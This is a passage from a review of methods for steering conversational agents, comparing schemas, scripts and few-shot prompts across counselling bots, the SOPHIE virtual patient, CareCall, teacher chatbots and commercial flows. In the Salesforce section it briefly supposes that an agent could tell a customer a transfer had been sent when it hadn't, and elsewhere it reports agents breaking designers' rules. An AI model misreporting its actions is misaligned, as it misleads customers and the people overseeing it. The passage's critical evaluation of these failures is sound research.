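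The schema-guided agent was also slower and more expensive. It took an average of 8.8 seconds to reply, compared with 1.8 for the few-shot agent, and cost $0.28 per conversation instead of $0.07. Newer models have changed the prices and speeds, but the schema-guided agent still requires extra steps.

### Following psychologists' scripts

Another way to steer a counselling agent is to give it the questions that experts would ask. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) had fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology write scripts to help users become more physically active. The scripts contain 1,876 remarks on 26 topics, from setting a goal to coping with bad weather, and each topic branches according to the user's answers.

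In one script, the agent first asks how confident the user is, from 0 to 10, of reaching tomorrow's step goal. If the user says seven, the agent asks why not five, then what it would take to reach nine. If the user doesn't know, the agent offers to share some tips.

In the first study, 43 people tried four agents in varying order and rated them from 1 to 5. One agent was rule-based and followed the scripts exactly. Another was plain GPT-4o, given only a role, a counselling method and a description of the topic. A third was GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts, and the fourth had the topic's entire script in its prompt.

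| Measure | Rule-based | Plain model | Fine-tuned | Script in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions asked | 98.8% | 12.6% | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Topics brought to a natural end | 100.0% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| Quality of language | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Use of motivational interviewing, as users saw it | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

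The agent with the script in its prompt asked nearly as many of the experts' questions as the rule-based one and got the highest ratings. One user liked that it could answer a specific question and then return to the earlier subject. Another disliked the rule-based agent's pre-set responses, and a third found the plain model unclear and sometimes didn't know what to say to it.

The plain model's 12.6% in the first row of the table means only that it didn't happen to ask the experts' questions, which it had never seen, and not that it counselled badly. Its users rated its empathy almost as highly as the scripted model's. The scripted model's significant advantages over the plain one were in keeping to the topic and following motivational interviewing. Its advantages in empathy and motivation were significant against the rule-based agent.

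The fine-tuned model did surprisingly poorly, even though it had trained on the scripts it was supposed to follow. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had trouble when users went off the script, which they were free to do. The prompted model had access to the script at every turn, while the fine-tuned model had to reproduce it from training.

### Why this is closer to a schema than to few-shot prompting

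The psychologists' script in the prompt is a plan for the present conversation. It contains the questions to ask and the routes between them, and the prompt includes rules for using it, such as finding the branch that fits the user's answer and moving through the script one level at a time. Although the script is written as exchanges between a therapist and a client, it differs from few-shot examples, which come from other conversations and leave the model to infer what to do in the present one.

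This makes the method similar to Mehri and Eskenazi's graph and to the policy skeleton in SGP-TOD. As in SGP-TOD, the model can depart from the policy. The rules tell it to adapt when no branch fits, while staying close to the script. The first study is therefore good evidence that a current language model can follow a written policy in a counselling conversation, but not evidence about few-shot prompting.

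### Ten days with a partial script

Writing out every branch takes a lot of expert time. In their second study, Sun and colleagues tested an agent that needed only the experts' topics, questions and advice. At each turn, one model call chose a strategy (question, reflection or advice), and a second wrote the reply. The model had to paraphrase the experts' questions and advice but could write reflections freely. This agent used 704 of the experts' remarks, or 37.5% of the full set. The team did not measure how much time this saved.

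The strategy step often failed to predict what a human therapist would do. Before the study, GPT-4 had matched the therapist's strategy 50.0% of the time on one set of recorded sessions and 33.6% on another, in which a single reply could combine several strategies. The researchers considered this good enough because more than one strategy is often appropriate.

Twenty-one people used a phone app for ten days. Everyone spent five days with the rule-based agent and five with a language model, which had the full script for one group and the partial script for the other. Users rated the two versions of the language model almost identically. The one with the full script scored 3.83 for motivational interviewing and 3.54 for empathy, and the one with the partial script scored 3.90 and 3.70. However, each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between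 the scripts.

The app also counted steps, so this is the only experiment here that measured behaviour outside the conversation. Average daily steps rose with both language models but fell with the rule-based agent until the fourth day, then partly recovered. The researchers don't report a statistical test of this difference, and with so few people, one rainy weekend or a long walk could affect the averages.

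Over five days, average motivation rose from 3.74 to 4.07 with the rule-based agent, 4.13 with the full script and 4.14 with the partial one. In the researchers' statistical model, the language models had a larger effect than these averages suggest, but the rule-based agent, which used no language model, still did fairly well.

### Casual talk in French

Casual conversation has no professional method to follow, so the agent's role and manner matter more. In *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2024) tried to steer both with a structured description and no examples. Their prompt had separate sections for the task, the agent's personality and situation, the style of reply, and the conversation so far. They used Vicuna-13B, a small open model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

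Eleven people chatted in French with Vicuna and with BlenderBot, an older model fine-tuned for conversation. Other people rated 72 of the conversations from 1 to 5.

| Quality | BlenderBot | Vicuna, short prompt | Vicuna, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.95 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Keeping the conversation going | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| Seeming human | 3.00 | 2.74 | 3.40 |

The structured prompt made Vicuna seem considerably more human but barely changed its coherence, which the researchers attribute to the model itself. Vicuna still talked much more than its users did. Software had to remove unfinished sentences before users saw them, so the ratings reflect the combined effect of the prompt and this filter.

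In a second task, four users discussed a picture with an agent and tried to guess what it was promoting. The raters gave Vicuna 4.25 for keeping the conversation going, while a human who secretly played the agent scored 3.21. Vicuna's prompt encouraged it to ask questions, and the rating guidelines rewarded reviving the conversation. Vicuna's higher score doesn't mean that people would rather talk to it, especially since the human scored slightly higher for seeming human.

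Njifenjou and colleagues also tested the example-only prompt from *Few-Shot Bot*. Each combination of model and prompt talked to a copy of itself instead of to human users, and people then chose between the resulting conversations. The few-shot prompt ranked ninth out of 11. Its low rank reflects the model more than the examples, because the prompt ran on LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and it beat both role-play prompts on that same model.

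### Following the method and pleasing the user

The two counselling experiments had different results on whether users like an agent that keeps to its method. In Zeng and Nakano's, the agent that best followed motivational interviewing left people less motivated than the one that gave advice. In Sun's, the agent with the script in its prompt followed it closely and was popular. A likely reason is that the psychologists' scripts in Sun's experiment include advice. People come for advice, and they are better served by an agent that asks three questions and then offers some tips than by one that answers every request with another question.

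Structure can also be both useful and annoying. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people used an agent that asked a series of questions to help them see a stressful situation differently. They said the questions helped them consider other perspectives and find solutions. Several participants also found the agent scripted or repetitive, and one complained that "it wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation".

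A counselling service ultimately wants to help people change, and adherence and liking are both different from that goal. Even if research shows that a method helps when human counsellors use it, the same words may not help when they come from software. Liking matters because people stop using an agent they dislike, but people may also like an agent because it flatters them or saves them effort.

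Many real users would leave if the agent ignored their requests, but Zeng and Nakano's paid participants had to send 20 messages to finish the task, so the experiment misses part of the problem. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have cared more about finishing than about their diet. The instructions explained motivational interviewing and asked people to develop a plan, so participants arrived better prepared, and perhaps more willing to change, than someone whose doctor has told them to drink less.

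Most studies also ask for ratings immediately after the conversation. *PsyProbe* (2026) used a stronger comparison than most. Its 27 participants discussed the same topic with a prompted GPT, an agent that models the user's state, and a certified human counsellor. But it too measured emotional change with a questionnaire straight after each session. Immediate ratings don't measure later behaviour, and someone who leaves a session determined not to drink may still drink that evening.

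Longer studies don't necessarily find that a better-guided agent improves people's lives. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) followed 45 people for 30 days as they learned mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions. One group used a web page, another used a general chatbot, and the third used a chatbot with guidance from the therapy and practice scenarios. People with the guided chatbot practised most regularly and had longer conversations than those with the general chatbot, but the three groups differed less clearly in how they said they were doing.

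## A virtual cancer patient, from hand-written schemas to a language model

A team at the University of Rochester began using schemas for open-ended conversation before language models were capable of it. Its first agents made small talk, and a later one plays a cancer patient who asks how long she has left to live. The most recent version combines schemas with a language model, so the project shows which parts of a hand-written system its designers chose to keep.

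### Small talk with LISSA

LISSA is an animated character for practising casual conversation, with automatic feedback on habits such as smiling and eye contact. *Managing Casual Spoken Dialogue Using Flexible Schemas* (Razavi, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions, one for students preparing for speed dating and one for autistic teenagers.

LISSA's schema is a list of events that the designers expect, with no slots. The events usually come in threes: LISSA asks a question, the user replies, and LISSA reacts. The designers can leave the second and third open, because they can't know what the user will say.

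To choose a reaction, the system first rewrites the user's reply as a "gist clause", a short, plain statement that makes sense on its own. If LISSA has asked whether the user has seen the new *Star Wars* film, "Yes, I have" becomes "I have seen the new Star Wars movie". The system uses hand-written patterns that can match categories of words as well as specific words. For example, it labels "astrophysics" as physics, an academic course and a challenging course, so one pattern can cover many subjects.

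LISSA's last question determines which patterns the system tries. It looks for a direct answer, a general theme, a question from the user, or the answer to a question planned for later. If the user says their favourite place to eat is the Dinosaur Barbecue, the system deletes a later question about whether they have ever been there. It can also add events, and *A Virtual Conversational Agent for Teens with Autism* (2018) describes how it inserts smaller schemas into the plan to make the conversation more spontaneous.

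Gist clauses also let designers reuse their work, because a reaction to "My favorite food is Thai food" suits almost any conversation in which somebody says that. *Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (2019) reports that designers could reuse many sets of questions, answers and reactions across casual conversations.

The early results were encouraging but limited. Eight research assistants rated transcripts of the speed-dating version about as highly as transcripts in which a hidden human had chosen LISSA's replies. However, the human mostly picked replies from a menu, and the researchers favoured transcripts with the fewest typed replies, so the ratings did not compare LISSA with free human conversation. Seven autistic teenagers gave LISSA 3.8 out of 5 for understanding them and 3.0 for being almost as real as a person. LISSA's task was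 also fairly easy because it led the conversation and the teenagers never asked it anything.

### Eta's schemas

In a medical appointment, either person may ask a question or change the subject. *A Flexible Schema-Guided Dialogue Management Framework* (Kane, Giugno et al., 2022) presents Eta, a general-purpose successor to LISSA's software, and uses it to build SOPHIE, a virtual patient with lung cancer. Medical students usually practise with hired actors, known as standardised patients, who are expensive and not always available.

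In *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE*, Ali, Sen and colleagues analysed 382 visits between people with late-stage cancer and their oncologists. They found that patients were more likely to misunderstand their prognosis when doctors lectured more. The project was meant to address this problem.

Eta writes its schemas in a formal logic. In plain English, the one for asking about test results is:

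```
Schema: ask about test results
Goal: the patient knows the answer to "What do my test results mean?"
Expected events:
  1. The patient asks some version of this question
  2. The doctor replies
  3. The patient reacts to the reply
```

A schema can also list conditions that should hold before or during the conversation, and give each event a certainty from 0 to 1. If an event has a certainty of 1, the system waits until it happens. If the certainty is lower, the system waits for a while and then moves on. *Schema-Based Dialogue Management* (Kane, 2024) describes an agent that teaches people to build an arch from toy blocks. Its schema gives the user's reply to each instruction a certainty of only 0.4, because many people will just move the block.

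### One turn with the patient

In one practice conversation, SOPHIE asked what her scan results meant, and the trainee replied that there was bad news and the cancer had grown and spread. The system would reduce this reply to a gist clause such as "Your cancer has spread" by matching it against patterns for answers to SOPHIE's last question and general patterns for remarks that change the subject. It would then use about 200 other rules to infer what the trainee had done, in this case being explicit and telling SOPHIE about her condition.

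The planner compares this with the next expected event, which is a reply. The two match, so the plan advances to SOPHIE's reaction. If the doctor had already explained the results, the schema's goal would be met and the planner could skip the question. If the schema ended without an explanation, the planner could try a fallback, such as a different schema. If the doctor mentioned chemotherapy, the planner could expand the plan with a smaller schema in which SOPHIE asks about side effects.

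Additional patterns supply the wording of SOPHIE's reply, and another set of rules assigns an emotion, such as sadness or worry, which controls the voice and face.

The designers also used schemas to make trainees practise particular skills. In the empathy session, SOPHIE asks why her pain has been getting worse. If the trainee's answer shows no empathy, she reacts mildly. She reacts more strongly to a second such answer, and after a third she says she needs a break and the session stops for feedback. If the trainee shows empathy at any point, SOPHIE acknowledges it. A schema graph like Mehri and Eskenazi's could encode the same branches, but Eta's planner can also change their order as the conversation develops.

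All this took a lot of writing. Kane counts 103 smaller schemas, more than 700 general patterns, and 37 sets of patterns for particular topics, each with about 28 patterns at its top level. Adding a topic took only 15 to 30 minutes, and someone without AI expertise learned to write patterns within a week. But the system can understand only what somebody has anticipated. A coach built this way would need a pattern for people who put off going in to work to understand the woman who sits in her car beforehand.

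### How often SOPHIE understood

Kane and colleagues tested SOPHIE on 397 turns from 15 people with medical training, who each had two spoken conversations with it. Two of the researchers who had designed the patterns judged every turn. The system extracted a correct gist in 39% of turns, a wrong one in 20% and none in 41%. It gave an appropriate reply in 49% of turns, asked the trainee to repeat or clarify in 28%, and gave an inappropriate reply in 24%. (The researchers counted a request to repeat as correct when speech recognition had failed.)

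When the system found a gist, 72% of its replies were appropriate. Together, these figures imply that only about one reply in six was appropriate when it found none. The main problem was therefore recognising what the doctor had said, rather than deciding what a patient would say next.

When SOPHIE had no gist to work from, she either asked for clarification or gave a stock reply, and both could go badly. One trainee offered to talk about the CT scan, was asked to speak more clearly, and repeated the sentence, which failed again. When SOPHIE said she worried about not being there for her family, a trainee answered, "I hear that family is very important to you." SOPHIE gave the stock reply, "I suppose these things can be hard to predict."

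For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT, a language model built for conversation, on transcripts of actors playing cancer patients. After they dropped the turns with serious speech-recognition errors, 167 crowd workers rated both systems' replies to the remaining 308 turns on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality of the reply | SOPHIE | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and natural | 4.15 | 3.49 |
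| Shows she understood the preceding turns | 3.29 | 3.03 |
| Fits her role as a cancer patient | 3.78 | 3.30 |
| Expresses appropriate emotions | 3.60 | 3.06 |

SOPHIE did significantly better on all four measures, but its lead was smallest on understanding. Its ratings for understanding fell into two groups, high and low, probably depending on whether the system had found a gist. Its lead in fluency is unsurprising because people wrote its lines.

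DialoGPT was a weak baseline by later standards. It was far smaller than GPT-3, which was already two years old, and Kane explains that DialoGPT was the largest model the team had the resources to train. It sometimes answered as the doctor instead of the patient, and it received only the last remark from each side as context for each reply. The result favours schemas over a small fine-tuned model, but doesn't show how they would have compared with a well-prompted large one.

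The raters judged one reply at a time. Kane and colleagues report that, over whole conversations, SOPHIE tended to repeat some replies and occasionally contradicted itself.

### Why the team preferred schemas to GPT-3

In *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system*, Haut, Wohn and colleagues (2023) say that they chose schemas over a large language model like GPT-3 to have more control. They explain that a language model could go "off the rails", and that an unpredictable patient might not give trainees the chance to practise a particular skill. This is a good reason, since a trainee can't practise responding to distress if the patient cheerfully accepts the news.

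They also cite an argument that language models don't truly understand language. That is a weaker reason to prefer Eta, since SOPHIE had done worst at understanding. The participants agreed with the crowd workers on this. They found SOPHIE's replies relevant to her illness but unnatural and illogical, and felt that she didn't understand them.

Even so, the practice seemed to help. The experiment had 30 participants, mostly medical students and nurses. Half watched an instructional video and practised with SOPHIE, with automatic feedback after each conversation, while the other half had no training. All then talked with a human actor, who rated their communication. The trained group's total score averaged 36.1 points, compared with 29.6 for the others. Haut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference came from the conversations and how much from the feedback.

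### Schemas of habits

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Kane and Schubert (2023) then tried using schemas to guide a language model instead of replacing one. They wanted an agent to talk about its invented life in more detail than a list of facts allows. Given a fact such as "I work in a bookstore", GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short passage about what this usually involves and converted it into a schema of the habit. The bookstore schema includes the agent's goal (to help customers find books), things that stay true during a shift (customers visit), and typical events (tidying the shelves when the shop is empty).

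At each turn, the system retrieves the schema most similar to the user's last remark and puts its header and five most relevant facts in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo then either replies freely or paraphrases a sentence the designer supplied. For paraphrasing, the prompt also includes three worked examples, so this method combines a schema with few-shot prompting.

The researchers compared both methods with a prompt that contained only the basic facts about the character. In 100 sample conversations, raters found the paraphrased reply more engaging 47% of the time and the plain one 21% of the time, and the rest were ties. Free replies with a schema beat the plain ones 40% to 24%. The raters often disagreed with each other, and the paraphrasing method had an advantage because the sentence it was given to paraphrase was the human reply from the dataset.

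The schemas did not give the designer more control over the message. On a measure of similarity to the intended sentence, free replies with a schema scored 35.0 and plain replies 35.6, while paraphrasing a supplied sentence scored 55.6. The habits gave the model more to talk about, but the message came from the supplied sentence, which Kane and Schubert note the model occasionally ignored.

More detail isn't always better. In one example, a user says he lost his job at a pet shop. The plain model asks why he was fired. With the schema, the model offers sympathy and then suggests books about pets, and the paraphrased reply turns to the agent's own job and chemistry degree. The plain reply seems the best of the three. The replies with schemas were also two and a half to three times as long as the plain model's, which would be a serious fault in a counsellor.

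### A patient with both

The current SOPHIE also uses both methods. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* that their schema-only patient sounded scripted and lacked variety, while patients run entirely by a language model tended to drift off the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo was especially prone to drifting and to making things up.

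In the combined system, the schemas still track the conversation and set out how each session should develop. If the trainee's remark matches a schema, the schema produces an emotion and a template for the reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo must then write a natural reply that strictly follows the template. If nothing matches, the model replies freely.

This deals with the worst failure of the 2022 version, since SOPHIE no longer has to ask a doctor to repeat a sentence three times. But it also leaves the designers with the least control when a conversation goes somewhere they didn't expect. Haut and colleagues don't report how often the model replied freely, so readers can't tell how much of the conversation the schemas steered.

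A classifier also checks each remark for three skills: showing empathy, being explicit about the illness, and empowering the patient to ask questions and take part in decisions. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, an earlier account of the trial, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) say that SOPHIE becomes more distressed when a trainee fails to respond to her feelings, and that the conversation ends after three failures or once the trainee has shown the skill several times.

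The classifier can evidently make mistakes. In a sample transcript, a trainee tells SOPHIE that her cancer has spread and, later, that she has only a few months left. The system labels both remarks as empathy, perhaps because each includes "I am afraid". Such an error could affect SOPHIE's next reaction and the feedback the trainee receives.

### The randomised trial

Between June and December 2024, Haut and colleagues tested the new SOPHIE with 51 healthcare students and practitioners. Everyone watched a video about the three skills and had a video call with an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. The researchers then randomly assigned 26 people to SOPHIE and 25 to reading about the same skills. Both groups had up to 30 minutes. The SOPHIE group had a short conversation for each skill, followed by feedback. Everyone then talked with an actor again, about a different case.

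The actor and four other reviewers rated each conversation. The actors didn't know which training a participant had received, and the reviewers also didn't know which conversation came first. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the additional improvement with SOPHIE and its 95% confidence interval.

| Skill | Reading: before, after | SOPHIE: before, after | Extra improvement |
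|---|---|---|---|
| Empowering the patient | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.17) |
| Being explicit | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) |
| Showing empathy | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Overall | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) |

This is good evidence that half an hour with SOPHIE improves how people talk to an actor later the same day, and that it helps more than reading does. The outcome measure is also stronger than in most experiments with conversational agents, because it is based on observers watching the trainees talk to another human rather than on the trainees' opinion of the software.

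The size of the benefit is less certain because the SOPHIE group happened to start lower on every skill, and people who score low once tend to score closer to average the next time. The group finished only slightly ahead overall and level on empathy. If a group that starts 0.07 lower would normally finish about 0.05 lower, the overall benefit would be 0.07 instead of 0.09. The groups' starting scores differed significantly only for empowering the patient. The SOPHIE group still improved more on that skill (0.16 against 0.08) when Haut and colleagues excluded people whose scores fell outside the range the two groups shared.

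The journal's record of the submitted version, *The Effects of Generative AI Virtual Patient in Serious Illness Communication Skills* (2026), lists the trial as registered retrospectively, so no public plan specified the outcomes in advance. Nobody has measured whether the improvement lasts or whether real patients benefit. The trial also had no group that practised with an actor, which is the method SOPHIE is meant to supplement.

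### Training results and steering

The trial provides much weaker evidence about steering. SOPHIE users received practice and personal feedback, while readers received neither, so either could explain the difference. Participants rated the feedback's quality at 4.7 out of 5 and the virtual patient's realism at 3.4. Some complained of robotic lines, such as SOPHIE thanking them for letting her express her emotions. The feedback also relied on few-shot prompting, with a second language model writing suggestions from the transcript, course material and examples of each skill.

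The trainees in the 2023 experiment also did better than their control group, although they had found the patient's replies illogical. This is another reason not to treat trainees' progress as a measure of how well the virtual patient was steered. A virtual patient may only need to raise the right subjects and react roughly as expected for people to learn from the feedback.

Researchers could test the schemas by giving one group of trainees the combined SOPHIE and another the same language model with only a description of the patient. Both groups would get the same feedback, and the researchers could count how often each patient left her role or failed to give the trainee a chance to practise the skill. Haut and colleagues expect the schemas to make SOPHIE less dependent on the choice of language model, but they haven't yet tested it with different ones.

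GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably stay on the subject for a five-minute conversation without templates. The virtual patient might still soften too easily, as cold personas tend to, and trainees would then learn the wrong lesson. A rule that she gets more upset each time a trainee ignores her feelings could remain useful even if the model needs no other help with the conversation.

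## Reports from services in use and from designers

Services in use get requests that no experimenter planned for. A man living alone asks a telephone agent to have his refrigerator fixed, and a health official wants the same agent to screen people for dementia. Researchers learn of such cases from interviews, conversation logs and designers' accounts of their own work. These sources seldom include a comparison group, and companies that sell agents have a reason to describe their remedies favourably.

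### Writing training conversations for CareCall

CareCall, a service from the Korean internet company NAVER, phones people who live alone. It calls once or twice a week and talks with them about everyday life for two or three minutes. The calls have no task to complete, but the designers set firm rules for what the agent could say. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) lists these rules in a "role specification". The agent must be polite and present itself as an AI that phones people, so it can't invite anyone for a walk. It can't bring up the weather, because it doesn't know the date, and it can't promise to play a song or phone someone's daughter. The specification is a kind of schema, but it consists mostly of prohibitions and has no slots.

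The team had no recorded conversations that fitted the role, so they wrote 250 of their own on 89 topics. They gave a language model, HyperCLOVA, one of these conversations and a short description of the agent, and the model wrote both sides of a new conversation. It produced 25,000 this way. Workers then read each one up to the first reply that broke the specification. They kept the agent's earlier replies as good examples and that reply as a bad one, and discarded everything after it. Only 30.4% of the generated remarks were kept, although many of the discarded ones may have been harmless. Checking a conversation took about a minute and a half, compared with nearly twenty minutes to write one.

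Bae and colleagues used both kinds of example for fine-tuning. If the model gives a token of the reply the probability *p*, training tries to make these quantities small:

*−log p, for tokens in a good reply*
*−log(1 − p), for tokens in a bad reply*

The second quantity grows as *p* approaches 1, so the model learns to avoid the bad replies as well as to imitate the good ones.

Workers then chatted with several versions of the agent and corrected any unsuitable reply.

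| How the agent produced its replies | Replies that needed correction |
|---|---|
| Description and one example in the prompt | 35.8% |
| The same, with a classifier to block bad replies | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned on good replies | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned on good and bad replies | 3.8% |
| Approved replies where one fits, otherwise the fine-tuned model | 2.6% |
| The same, retrained with the workers' corrections | 2.0% |

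The examples were much more useful for producing training data than for steering the agent directly. With only the prompt, the agent broke the rules about its identity or abilities in about 15% of its replies, and another 16% made no sense. The final version took nearly two-thirds of its replies from the stock of approved ones, which is safe but could become monotonous. The workers had instructions to behave like typical users, so the low error rates don't cover people who try to provoke the agent. A current model would also break far fewer of these rules from a prompt alone.

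### What people wanted from the calls

The live service used few-shot prompting as well. At every turn, the system retrieved 20 relevant conversations from the collection and put them in the prompt of a larger HyperCLOVA model, which NAVER had also trained to avoid unsuitable phrases. For *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (2023), Jo, Epstein and colleagues observed focus groups with 14 users in Seoul and interviewed users, developers and the "teleoperators" who monitored the calls. By then 20 Korean municipalities were using CareCall.

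People liked being able to talk about more than their health. One user told the agent he was drawing, and it replied that it would like to learn to draw too, which made him want to say more about his work. The teleoperators found that these conversations gave them a good idea of how each person was living. But the focus groups excluded anyone who had missed more than a week of calls, and so left out people who had given up on the service.

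The developers had trouble controlling the agent. Early versions suggested going hiking or to karaoke together, although none of the example conversations contained such an invitation. The agent once told a user that it hoped he would stay healthy so that he wouldn't burden his family. To correct this, the developers had to work out which pattern in the examples or the model's training had led to the remark and then change the data, whereas with a rule-based agent they could have edited a line in its script.

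Some local officials wanted the agent to ask about medication on every call, or to include a dementia questionnaire. Jo and colleagues heard about these requests from the developers and didn't interview the officials. The developers said they could make a question more likely by training on conversations that contained it, but couldn't guarantee that the agent would ask it. A booking schema with one required slot and a program to check it would have guaranteed that.

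CareCall had something like slots. After each call, software classified the person's meals, sleep, general health, exercise and outings as positive, negative or unknown, and raised an alert for symptoms such as chest pain. The teleoperators used this record, but it didn't guide the conversation, so an "unknown" for meals didn't prompt the agent to ask whether the person was eating.

The agent also needed different examples for different groups. It was likely to answer a mention of backache with "It happens as we age", which might suit a seventy-year-old but would sound odd to someone of forty-five. Someone with early dementia who complains of forgetfulness needs follow-up questions, but the agent might say that it forgets things too. The developers considered new sets of examples too expensive because they would have to generate and check conversations almost from scratch. CareCall's examples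 had to cover whatever a lonely person might bring up, so it needed the kind of data collection that few-shot prompting was supposed to avoid. A developer could now put users' ages and conditions in the system prompt, which would probably prevent the remark about ageing but would not guarantee that the agent asked about medication.

### Designers who had only a prompt

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Herding AI Cats*, used prompts to steer a GPT-3 chatbot. They wanted it to guide people through a recipe in the charming style of chef Carla Lalli's cooking videos. They could often correct a single fault by adding an instruction, but its effect depended heavily on its wording and its place in the prompt, and instructions that worked separately didn't always work together. They had the most trouble getting GPT-3 to indicate when it lacked an answer. Their prompts became so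 prescriptive that they removed much of the flexibility that had made a language model attractive.

*Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts* (2023), now dated, describes designers who asked ChatGPT for a conversation and often got bullet points, a lecture or a block of questions. Sometimes ChatGPT wrote the student's part as well.

For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers prompted OpenAI models to talk with people who post toxic comments, using different strategies such as telling stories, appealing to group norms or encouraging self-reflection. Team members tested the bots without knowing which one they were using. The most common problem was that the bots behaved too much alike, so the researchers had to strengthen the instructions for each strategy.

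The best recent evidence comes from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 900 conversations between users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up by writing instructions. A language model, which had agreed well with human coders on a sample of 45 conversations, checked each conversation against the teacher's prompt. In 53.8% of conversations the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher required, and in 10.1% it gave incorrect content. Most of the chatbots were running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported the data, but the conversations go back to February 2025, so many of them probably used older models. Five chatbots account for over half of the conversations.

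Liu and colleagues then ran a controlled trial, which is rare in this kind of research. They assigned 200 college students to ten of the chatbots, either unchanged or with added prompts. These prompts addressed six common faults, such as asking several questions at once. The system also had the model extract a list of what the teacher wanted the learner to do, and included this list at every turn.

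| Fault | Original chatbots | With added prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a limit set by the teacher | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave the answer too early | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Prompts can evidently correct an agent's manner, but they had much less effect on skipped steps, even when the model had a list of the steps. The list is close to a schema, but the model itself had to determine which steps the learner had completed, and no program enforced its decision. The increase in early answers resembles the problem with GPT-3, where an instruction could work but disrupt something else. Liu and colleagues suspect that discouraging questions and excessive guidance made the chatbots more likely to give the answer. The students in the trial were acting out a scenario rather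 than doing their own coursework, so they may have minded a premature answer less than their teachers would.

### Examples inside a fixed flow

Commercial builders increasingly let a program keep track of the steps in a conversation. In PolyAI's *Few-shot prompting*, a guide for developers who use the company's platform, the designer divides a call into a flow of steps and can put two to five examples in each. A step that collects a caller's surname has three examples, in which one caller says "Smith", another says "de la Cruz", and a third spells out H-O-W-E before saying "Howe". Each example pairs a short reply with the function call that saves the name.

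The flow determines what information the agent must collect next, and the examples help it recognise the answer and phrase a reply. Each step has its own examples, so they can cover more of the conversation than those in the coaching prompt, which cover only the start. PolyAI warns that the agent may copy the examples if there are too many, and advises designers to keep them separate from if-then rules so that the model doesn't confuse the two.

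At each step, the model receives the prompts for earlier steps and the recorded state only if the designer passes them on. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what a later step will need. This is easy for a surname but hard for something a person mentioned in passing ten minutes earlier.

### Salesforce's return to scripts

Salesforce, which sells customer-service and sales software, first built its Agentforce agents so that the language model made every decision. The company now considers this a mistake for complicated procedures. According to Salesforce, agents could handle the same request in different ways, and they lost information when a conversation wandered or returned to steps the customer had finished. Since February 2026 it has offered Agent Script, a language in which designers write some instructions as code and leave others for the model to interpret.

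Its example is a bank transfer. The agent asks for the source account, the destination and the amount, and code checks each one. The platform hides the transfer action from the model until every check succeeds. If the amount is over the limit, code blocks the transfer, and the model discusses alternatives with the customer, such as sending a smaller sum. AnyTOD's model could overrule its program, and the Model Context Protocol lets the model decide when to use tools. Here, the model can't call the transfer action while it is hidden, though it could presumably still tell a customer that the money had been sent when it hadn't.

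Even coded rules don't always run. Salesforce warns that if an action's result goes straight to the customer, the platform skips any rules the designer placed after the model's turn. A designer who didn't know this could rely on a check that never ran.

In the interview *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui, the head of the engineering team, explains why Salesforce moved towards explicit structure. Customers complained of "goal drift". For instance, an agent helping somebody fill in a home builder's inquiry form could abandon the form when the person asked about the weather in Austin. Developers responded by repeatedly rewriting their instructions, which Mui calls "doom-prompting". He cites OpenAI's AgentKit and ElevenLabs' workflows as signs that other companies are also moving towards explicit structure. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, that 90% consistency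 is not acceptable in finance or health care.

The complaint about drift is credible because people who aren't selling a product also make it. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 users of conversational agents named loss of context as a common failure, and some said they started a new conversation when it happened.

The evidence for the remedy is much thinner. Mui reports better case resolution and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site, but gives no figures and compares it with an older help centre that people had to browse, not with an unscripted agent. Salesforce credits scripted controls with fixing its quiz agent, and quotes a customer at Equitable Trust who is having "a lot more success controlling it". These statements may well be true, and the Genie experiment gives independent reasons to expect a program to help with forms. But the statements don't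 show how much Agent Script helps, or whether customers find the scripted agents more tiresome to talk to.

### Conversation or forms

Most of these commercial examples are task-oriented dialogue. A surname is a slot, and a bank transfer, much like the restaurant booking, has required slots and a confirmation. The language model lets people phrase things as they like and digress briefly, but the flow then brings them back to the form. If someone measured the success of such a product, we could infer little from the result about counselling or casual talk. Teachers' chatbots are a mixed case, since some explain course rules while others coach a student through an essay.

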